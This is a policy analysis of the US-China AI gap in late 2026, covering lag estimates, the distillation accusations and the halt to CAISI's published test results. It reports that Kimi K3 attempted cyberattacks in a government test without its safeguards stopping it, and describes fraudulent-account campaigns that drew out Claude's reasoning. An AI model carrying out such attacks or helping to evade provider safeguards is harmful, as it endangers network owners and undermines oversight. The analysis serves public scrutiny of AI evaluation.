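| Government cyber test | McGuire's description | About 6 months |

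Epoch AI's index and CAISI's score both use item response theory. scaling01 calculated K3's score from early results, some of them Moonshot's own, so the score was provisional.

Epoch AI had found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May. K3 was only four or five points behind Fable 5, but its lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months was no shorter than that average. By this rough comparison, the gap had narrowed in points but not in months.

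All six figures look backwards, at how long ago American models were as good as K3. An official might instead want to know how long China will take to reach today's best American model. If the gap is D points, American scores rise by *a* points a month and Chinese scores by *b*, then:

backward-looking lag = D / *a*

forward-looking lag = D / *b*

If the gap were eight points, and the United States improved by 1.5 points a month and China by 1 point, China would be 5.3 months behind by the first definition and eight months behind by the second. The two figures are equal only when both countries improve at the same speed.

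scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match the overall score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, around 23 December. Moonshot seems to have moved faster, at least in cybersecurity. It released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and that model performed about as well as Anthropic's later Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

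### Why the estimates of late 2026 disagree

By December an official could find respectable estimates of the lag that ranged from about two months to seven:

| Published | Analyst | Chinese model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

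The July figure comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which shows how much the estimated lag depends on the reference model. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not even the best model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was more than seven months, longer than the headline range. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of them.

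The lag also depends on the date it is counted back from. Raschka found that Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November, which were 52 and 64 days after that date. Raschka counted 93 days, to 3 December, the day he wrote, although neither model had changed in the meantime. A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly.

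Much of the difference between three months and six comes from the skills tested. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking ability. The best open-weight model on that scale was GLM-5.3, and K3.1 Pro was not out yet. Raschka's index covers general ability. UK AISI measured cyber ability in both July and December and concluded that the gap had "broadly held", so the two figures are not good evidence that China halved its lag in seven weeks. The lag also varies between ordinary skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

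The measured lag also varies with whether developers can see the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. As with PortBench, this may be because the private tests are harder.

All of these estimates compare models that people outside the companies could test. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for as long, and Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, Raschka's estimate would rise from 64 days to 106.

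Raschka, Epoch AI and UK AISI also compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are close because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a strong closed Chinese model would not appear in these figures. Raschka's data show a Chinese lead among open-weight models, so the alarm of July had a better basis in that narrower category. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

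The point of comparison for judging the American lead keeps changing. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest simulated network in every finished run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed that network.

### What people wanted Washington to do

People used K3 to support policies they already favoured. Sacks had argued for light regulation for years. In July his argument also countered Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, to let the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race.”* None of these conclusions follows from a leaderboard. Even if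 K3 had matched every American model, officials would still have needed evidence that regulation had slowed American companies, and most of the rules Sacks objected to were only proposals.

The threat to block Chinese models had a different basis, mainly the accusation that their developers had copied American ones (see the next section). CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes companies choosing Chinese models because they were cheaper, even though American models were more powerful. A ban would have affected those customers whether Chinese models were one month behind or eight.

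Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla supports open models and was pleased with the outcome, but it does not attribute the decision to the cyber test. It is harder to tell whether Sacks's argument succeeded, because officials who drop a proposed rule rarely say which argument persuaded them. In August, CNAS (2026) argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommended gathering better evidence about them while acting directly to weaken China's AI developers.

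The test results came early enough to inform the debate over a ban. The governments published them seven days after K3's launch and four days before the weights came out. But Axios had announced the end of the American lead six days before the results were published, and Bessent and Trump had already made their threats. Officials could not have used the results to stop the release, because American regulators have no authority over a Chinese company's decision to publish its weights.

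How soon test results become public depends on permission to publish as well as on the speed of testing. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The K3 assessment came out even though the administration had restricted CAISI's publications in June. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the department to explain those restrictions. To show what was at stake, he cited the K3 test, in which a Chinese model that anyone could now download had attempted cyberattacks and its safeguards had not stopped it.

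## The claim that Chinese models are copied from American ones

In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Many in Washington also claim that Chinese companies stay within months of the American frontier largely because they distil American models.

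If the claim is true, China's lag mostly measures how fast its developers can copy, and blocking their access to American models would widen it. Officials would also have less reason to fear that China will overtake the United States, because a company that depends on copying can't get far ahead of the models it copies. If the claim is false, blocking access would achieve little, and officials who believe the claim would be underestimating Chinese researchers.

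### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. It sends 50,000 programming problems to a stronger model, called the teacher, throws away the answers that don't work, and trains its own model, called the student, to predict the rest. The company can also reward the student for answers the teacher grades highly, or have the teacher write out its reasoning so that the student learns the steps as well as the answer.

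Distillation gives a developer the teacher model's text but not its parameters, so the developer can't use it to copy the whole model. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET, told senators that distillation mainly supplies training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of development (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

American companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build rival models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A company that ignores these terms breaks a contract, but AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

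### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to The News. OpenAI also reported signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

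| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing of product plans |

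DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, signed a memo that blamed entities "principally based in China" for industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models, but it named no companies (PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026)). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that distillation was "the critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to KEYT. The agencies also said that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026, according to Stan's *US intelligence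 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of distilled data.

### What Washington proposed and did

The House select committee held a hearing on 16 April called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, testified that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distilling American models. In his written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he asked Congress to create an anti-distillation task force. The NSA's AI Security Center would coordinate it with CAISI, the State Department and companies, and the task force would share intelligence about attacks and good ways of preventing them. Chan, who also testified, agreed that the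 campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them, but said the campaigns did not fully explain Chinese progress.

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios's memo, issued a day later, told departments to share intelligence with AI companies and help them strengthen their defences, but it imposed no penalties (The Next Web). By mid-October the government had not added any company to the Entity List in response to the distillation accusations, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The list is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that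 need a licence to receive American technology.

American companies moved faster. Anthropic introduced safeguards in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning.

### Evidence that belongs to the accusers

Anthropic can see who asked Claude what, but not what the other company did with the answers. Some of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could have come from engineers using Claude to write ordinary software. Anthropic argues that no normal customer sends tens of thousands of variations on one prompt through hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful mainly as training data. These patterns are good evidence of distillation if Anthropic has described the requests accurately and attributed them to the right company.

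Outsiders cannot check either point. Anthropic published one prompt, which it describes as an approximation of the real ones. Anthropic's task was also difficult because the proxy services that resell access to Claude mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI's warning signs of distillation include users who score the model's answers or generate large amounts of synthetic data (Semafor), but an American start-up testing its own chatbot might do both.

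The accusers also have a stake in the claim, because they compete with the Chinese companies. Anthropic used its report to defend the export controls it has long supported. It argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models. That may be true, but it makes the case for the controls hard to disprove, because good Chinese models no longer count as evidence against them.

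Google and xAI have also reported distillation. But the companies' reports are not fully independent, because the companies share technical indicators with one another and with the government, and Anthropic relied partly on other companies' observations. The three agencies can collect their own intelligence, so their advisory is strong support if they did, but much weaker if they mostly repeated what the companies told them.

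China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory the next day. It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The second point defends the practice but doesn't deny it. At a private meeting in July, Chinese officials had told Americans they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

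DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about OpenAI's memo (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*). It had partly addressed the claim in 2025, during Nature's peer review of its R1 paper. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web.

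### What outsiders can test

One popular piece of evidence is that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. Mahmood cites this as a sign of how much distillation DeepSeek had done. But people have been posting ChatGPT conversations online since 2022, so a model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek's answer to the reviewers implies. A developer can also filter the name out of its data, so a model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on a competitor's outputs.

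Researchers could instead measure how similar two models' answers are. Similar answers may come from distillation or from training on the same websites, so researchers would first need to know how similar two models' answers are when neither has learned from the other. The teacher model's owner could make the test much stronger by putting a faint statistical pattern into the text it sends to suspicious accounts. If the pattern later appeared in a Chinese model, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

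Mahmood's main argument is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that independent innovation is a very unlikely explanation. But a steady lag has other possible causes. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer that keeps up with new methods but has only a tenth of its competitors' compute would stay about 15 months behind without querying any American model.

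Timing is more informative in particular cases. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is less clear for Kimi K3, because Moonshot had about five weeks to query Anthropic's newest flagship and train on the answers. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one of K3's size from scratch.

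Published methods are the best evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and using the 10,750 examples this produced to further train an Alibaba model. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers show that Chinese researchers distil American models, sometimes openly. But they mostly concern smaller models and narrow skills, and a company has good reason not to mention distillation in the paper on its flagship model.

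### How much of the progress it explains

Toner told senators that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that public information did not show how much it helped. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up, since their scientists were innovative. Even Mahmood accepted that the effect was hard to estimate, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that Chinese AI was largely founded on it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

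The agencies inferred the importance of distillation partly from the scale of the campaigns, but the volume of distilled data is a poor guide to its effect. Thirty billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. But a small amount of training at the end can make a large difference, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1.

Test results don't settle whether a model was copied, either. Kratsios wrote in his memo that distilled models don't fully match the originals' performance but can appear comparable on select benchmarks (ASIS International). DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results in CAISI's test fit that description, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had much the same pattern of results.

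American companies' defences against distillation improved in late 2026, which created a natural test of the claim. If distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, Chinese models should now fall further behind American ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source who blamed the defences for part of the delay to Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. But a US rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power completely. If the lag grows in 2027, analysts will struggle to tell whether the defences or the chip rule caused it.

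### Anthropic's paper and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Anthropic made its broadest case on 14 May in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the two countries. *2028* credits Chinese companies with world-class talent but argues that they lack the chips to keep up on their own. It says they stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed these routes. The paper asks for tighter chip controls, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and more sharing of intelligence between companies and the government.

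Anthropic's best evidence on distillation comes from China. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese companies' business depends, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a way to avoid building one's own supply of training data. These sources had no obvious reason to flatter American companies. But the forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes that Washington closes every route at once, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for distillation. The forecast therefore wouldn't help an official decide whether to spend money on chip inspectors or on stopping distillation.

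Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the paper reads like religious doctrine and ignores contrary evidence. He lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, the sixth being that Chinese companies depend on distillation. He responds to that one in a footnote, where he cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to argue that Anthropic's broad language could hurt America's own AI developers. He also argues that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books is not the right one to complain. These are reasonable points about the remedy and about Anthropic, but neither bears on whether Chinese companies depend on distillation.

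Ding's main objection is to the timeline. Anthropic's chief executive had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper's forecast was by 2028. Ding argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI also takes decades, a lead of a year or two is worth less, and the risk that controls push China into building its own chip industry matters more. One reader responded that Ding had not taken seriously how fast AI might improve. Ding also notes that many of the people best placed to criticise the paper, including former Biden officials, now work for Anthropic.

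### What a neutral check would need

An examiner trusted by both the companies and the government could inspect the logs. Toner has suggested that auditors review other kinds of sensitive information inside an AI company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, and the same arrangement would suit access logs. The examiner could take a random sample of the 24,000 accounts, check how Anthropic had linked them to each company, and count how many belonged to ordinary customers.

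The examiner could also test whether a Chinese company had trained on the answers. Language models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text that wasn't in it. If the company's model has open weights, the examiner could measure how well it predicts the answers Claude sent to the suspicious accounts, compared with similar answers that never left Anthropic. If it predicted the first group much better, the company had almost certainly trained on those answers. The test would miss answers that the company had rewritten, and it couldn't detect the use of Claude as a grader.

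Researchers would need a controlled experiment to find out how much distillation helps. They could train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one on a teacher model's answers and the other on the same amount of data from other sources, and compare their scores on held-out tests. CAISI's scale could convert the difference in scores into months. American models were gaining roughly 58 points a month when CAISI tested V4 Pro, so if distilled data added 115 points, it would account for about two of that model's eight months. The American company that owns the teacher model would have to permit the experiment, because its terms restrict this use of its answers. The result would depend on how much distilled data the researchers used, so they would need the examiner's count of what the Chinese companies had collected.

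## The order to stop publishing US test results, June 2026

CAISI published the scores used in the US government's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind and explained how it combined them, so critics could challenge the estimate. On 9 June 2026, less than six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Nobody has released the instruction, so outsiders know about it only from unnamed officials and from what CAISI has published since.

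### What CAISI is supposed to do

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its new duties. One is to lead assessments of American and adversary AI systems and of "the state of international AI competition", which comes close to a mandate to check claims about the AI race. Lutnick also told CAISI to look for backdoors in rivals' systems and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

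Other duties on the list are harder to reconcile with neutral measurement. CAISI must guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, which gives it some reason to want American AI to look strong.

The founding statement does not require CAISI to publish test results. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, but that passage, which Khanna quotes, concerns censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI published its capability comparisons by choice, so officials could stop them without changing any rule.

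### April to July 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials acted when they realised where he had worked. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Someone who has just left a company that CAISI tests may have a conflict of interest, but an agency can usually deal with that by keeping them out of decisions about that company.

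Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over CAISI. In May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements from its website without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.

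On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that assigned part of CAISI's field to other agencies. The treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Companies can choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

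The instruction to CAISI became public a week later. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, describes it as a pause in public reports while agencies carried out the order. Officials feared that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

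Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. He works for the White House, not the Commerce Department. Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

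The first public objection from Congress came from a member of the president's party, the Republican senator Ted Budd, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal technology or tamper with American systems. But he argued that CAISI had helped the public see how Chinese models compared with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

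CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models the following month. It finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released a 21-page report on 17 July. On 23 July it released the results of a cyber test of Kimi K3 that it had run with UK AISI. Between the two releases, news broke that Fall was resigning after three months in the job.

Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, lifted it, or approved each report separately. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report also contains results for American models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench, the highest of any model in the report. So officials did not stop CAISI from publishing American models' hacking results, even for the model that had caused much of the alarm.

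When CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, it published a score for how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That subject is missing from both July reports, although it was the one the Action Plan had told CAISI to publish on.

In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick four questions, with answers due by 1 September. He wanted the reasons for the leadership changes, the missing web page and the limits on publication. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would measure and reduce the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. Khanna wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, while the Commerce Department had confirmed only that Fall was stepping down. He also cited "some experts" for the claim that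 China was only three to six months behind, which few offices were better placed to test than CAISI.

### The administration's answer and the position in December

Neither letter appears to have received a public reply. In June a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership" but did not answer the AP's specific questions, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

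In October, an unnamed White House official gave the fullest explanation, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House's decisions. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This explanation accounts for the change of management but not the limits on publication.

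The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing American AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

That autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead. Clayton therefore oversees the analysts who judge whether China is catching up and coordinates the policy that depends on their judgment. This makes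 it harder for the analysts to stay independent of political considerations, as ICD 203 requires.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was also the centre's acting director. The centre's stated duties had not changed. On 24 November NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed assessments of adversary systems and the state of international competition, with "SI" in place of "AI".

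The centre still issues guidance. On 5 December NIST was asking for comments on the centre's draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But the newest model assessment on NIST's list was the July test of Kimi K3. Moonshot had since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and UK AISI had tested it and published the result. The American centre may have tested it too and kept the results inside the government.

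### What secrecy protects

Testers have to hide held-out questions such as PortBench's from developers, but they can publish the scores. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave PortBench results to one decimal place without releasing the tasks, and described a private set of 30 malicious requests only in general terms. A developer could learn something from scores alone if it could submit many versions of a model and keep the highest scorers, but it can learn little from one score for each released model.

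Published results can also help attackers. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in, which is useful both to a criminal choosing a model and to the people who run such networks. Publication probably helps the defenders more in this case, because a criminal can download K3 and test it, but few small companies will do so themselves. A test built around an undisclosed flaw in a power grid would be different, because even a short account of the result might point attackers to the flaw. The NSA's classified process is a sensible place for such tests.

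Another reason for caution is that American companies volunteer their models for government testing, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off, and may stop if the results embarrass them. The centre could address this risk by publishing results only for models that customers can already use.

These reasons are all weak for tests of Chinese open-weight models, the tests most relevant to claims about the AI race. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website, so publishing the model's scores exposed no source and did not reduce the government's access. Publishing Eisenhower's U-2 photographs, by contrast, would have put the flights at risk.

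### What publication makes possible

CAISI published a score for each benchmark, so outsiders could see how heavily three hard tests weighed on DeepSeek V4 Pro's result and how a change of tests made GLM-5.2 look better than it was. If the lag estimate had been classified, officials might have received only a number of months, and outsiders could not have noticed either problem. Secret conclusions also tend to leak more easily than the evidence behind them. In 1976, Team B's findings leaked while the underlying intelligence stayed classified.

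Members of Congress can get classified briefings, but they can't quote them in an open hearing, and most witnesses couldn't respond to the classified material there. Allied governments see only what Washington chooses to share. When Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 test as proof of American leadership, anyone could check his claim against the report.

Publication also makes it harder for officials to pressure the testers. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others replied that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre could gain these and still have its findings altered or muted. Staff who have published their method and scores must explain any sudden change in either, which gives them a reason to resist a request to adjust a result.

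Letting officials choose which results to release could be worse than releasing none. Suppose a centre tests six Chinese models and finds lags of three, four, five, six, seven and eight months, an average of 5.5. If officials publish only the three longest, the public sees an average of seven, although every published figure is correct. An official who wanted more money for American AI could publish the three shortest and show an average of four. Medical regulators faced this problem when drug companies published only their successful trials, and they now require companies to register many trials in advance. The centre could likewise announce each test when it begins and commit to a release date.

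### Who else could check

Several proposals would give the job of checking to a stronger or more independent body.

| Proposal | Independence from the White House | Classified data | Speed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with a basis in law | Moderate; the president could still replace its head | Through other agencies | 22 days to test GLM-5.2, nine more to publish | $20 million in the current bill |
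| UK AISI as an outside check | High, but it answers to the British government | Only what Washington shares | Seven days for a partial test of Kimi K3 | Britain pays, roughly $80–90 million |
| A standing office that compares countries' technology | Depends on who appoints its head | Yes, if the law provides for it | Probably months for a full comparison | Unknown |
| An intelligence unit in a state AI project | Low | Full | Possibly hours for an urgent warning | Small beside the project itself |

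Congress has made the most progress on the first. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Transformer put that funding at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the Action Plan's tasks on AI readiness, roughly what Britain already spends on UK AISI.

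Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. A president could still remove its director, and officials could still withhold results unless Congress also added a duty to publish. A short clause would be enough, such as one requiring the centre to publish scores for any major foreign open-weight model within 60 days of the model's release. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

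Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a larger bill that would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome findings that hold companies back. The War Department would have its own conflict of interest, as the Air Force did when it estimated the size of the Soviet bomber fleet in the 1950s.

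UK AISI is the only one of the four that already exists and regularly publishes tests of Chinese models. It has more than three times CAISI's staff. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The White House can't order UK AISI to stay silent, and a joint report like the one on Kimi K3 is hard for either government to suppress alone. But Congress can't make UK AISI's director testify, and a British government might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed Washington. UK AISI also depends on American companies for early access to their models, and most of its published comparisons with China are about hacking.

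A standing office could combine tests with other kinds of evidence. When the Commerce Department and the White House gave very different estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2025, no office had the job of reconciling them in public. Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed a similar office in 2023, the Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would draw on both intelligence and commercial data. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a different body to accredit and fund the testers who check AI companies' safety claims, so that the companies no longer choose who examines them. The same separation would help with claims about the AI race, because the department that enforces the chip controls now also measures whether China is falling behind.

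Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development and proposes a "Geopolitics Division" inside the project. The division would track rivals' progress and plan for events such as an adversary building AGI or stealing the project's models. Its analysts would have the best access to secret intelligence and to engineers who could interpret it. For warnings about the project's own models, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959 and that cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The division could use the same channel.

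A project founded to beat China would lose much of its reason to exist if its own analysts found that China was not racing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for the project's technical staff to dissent on safety anonymously, and a board outside the chain of command with power to halt the work. The division's analysts would need the same protection, and the board would need to see their evidence as well as their conclusions.
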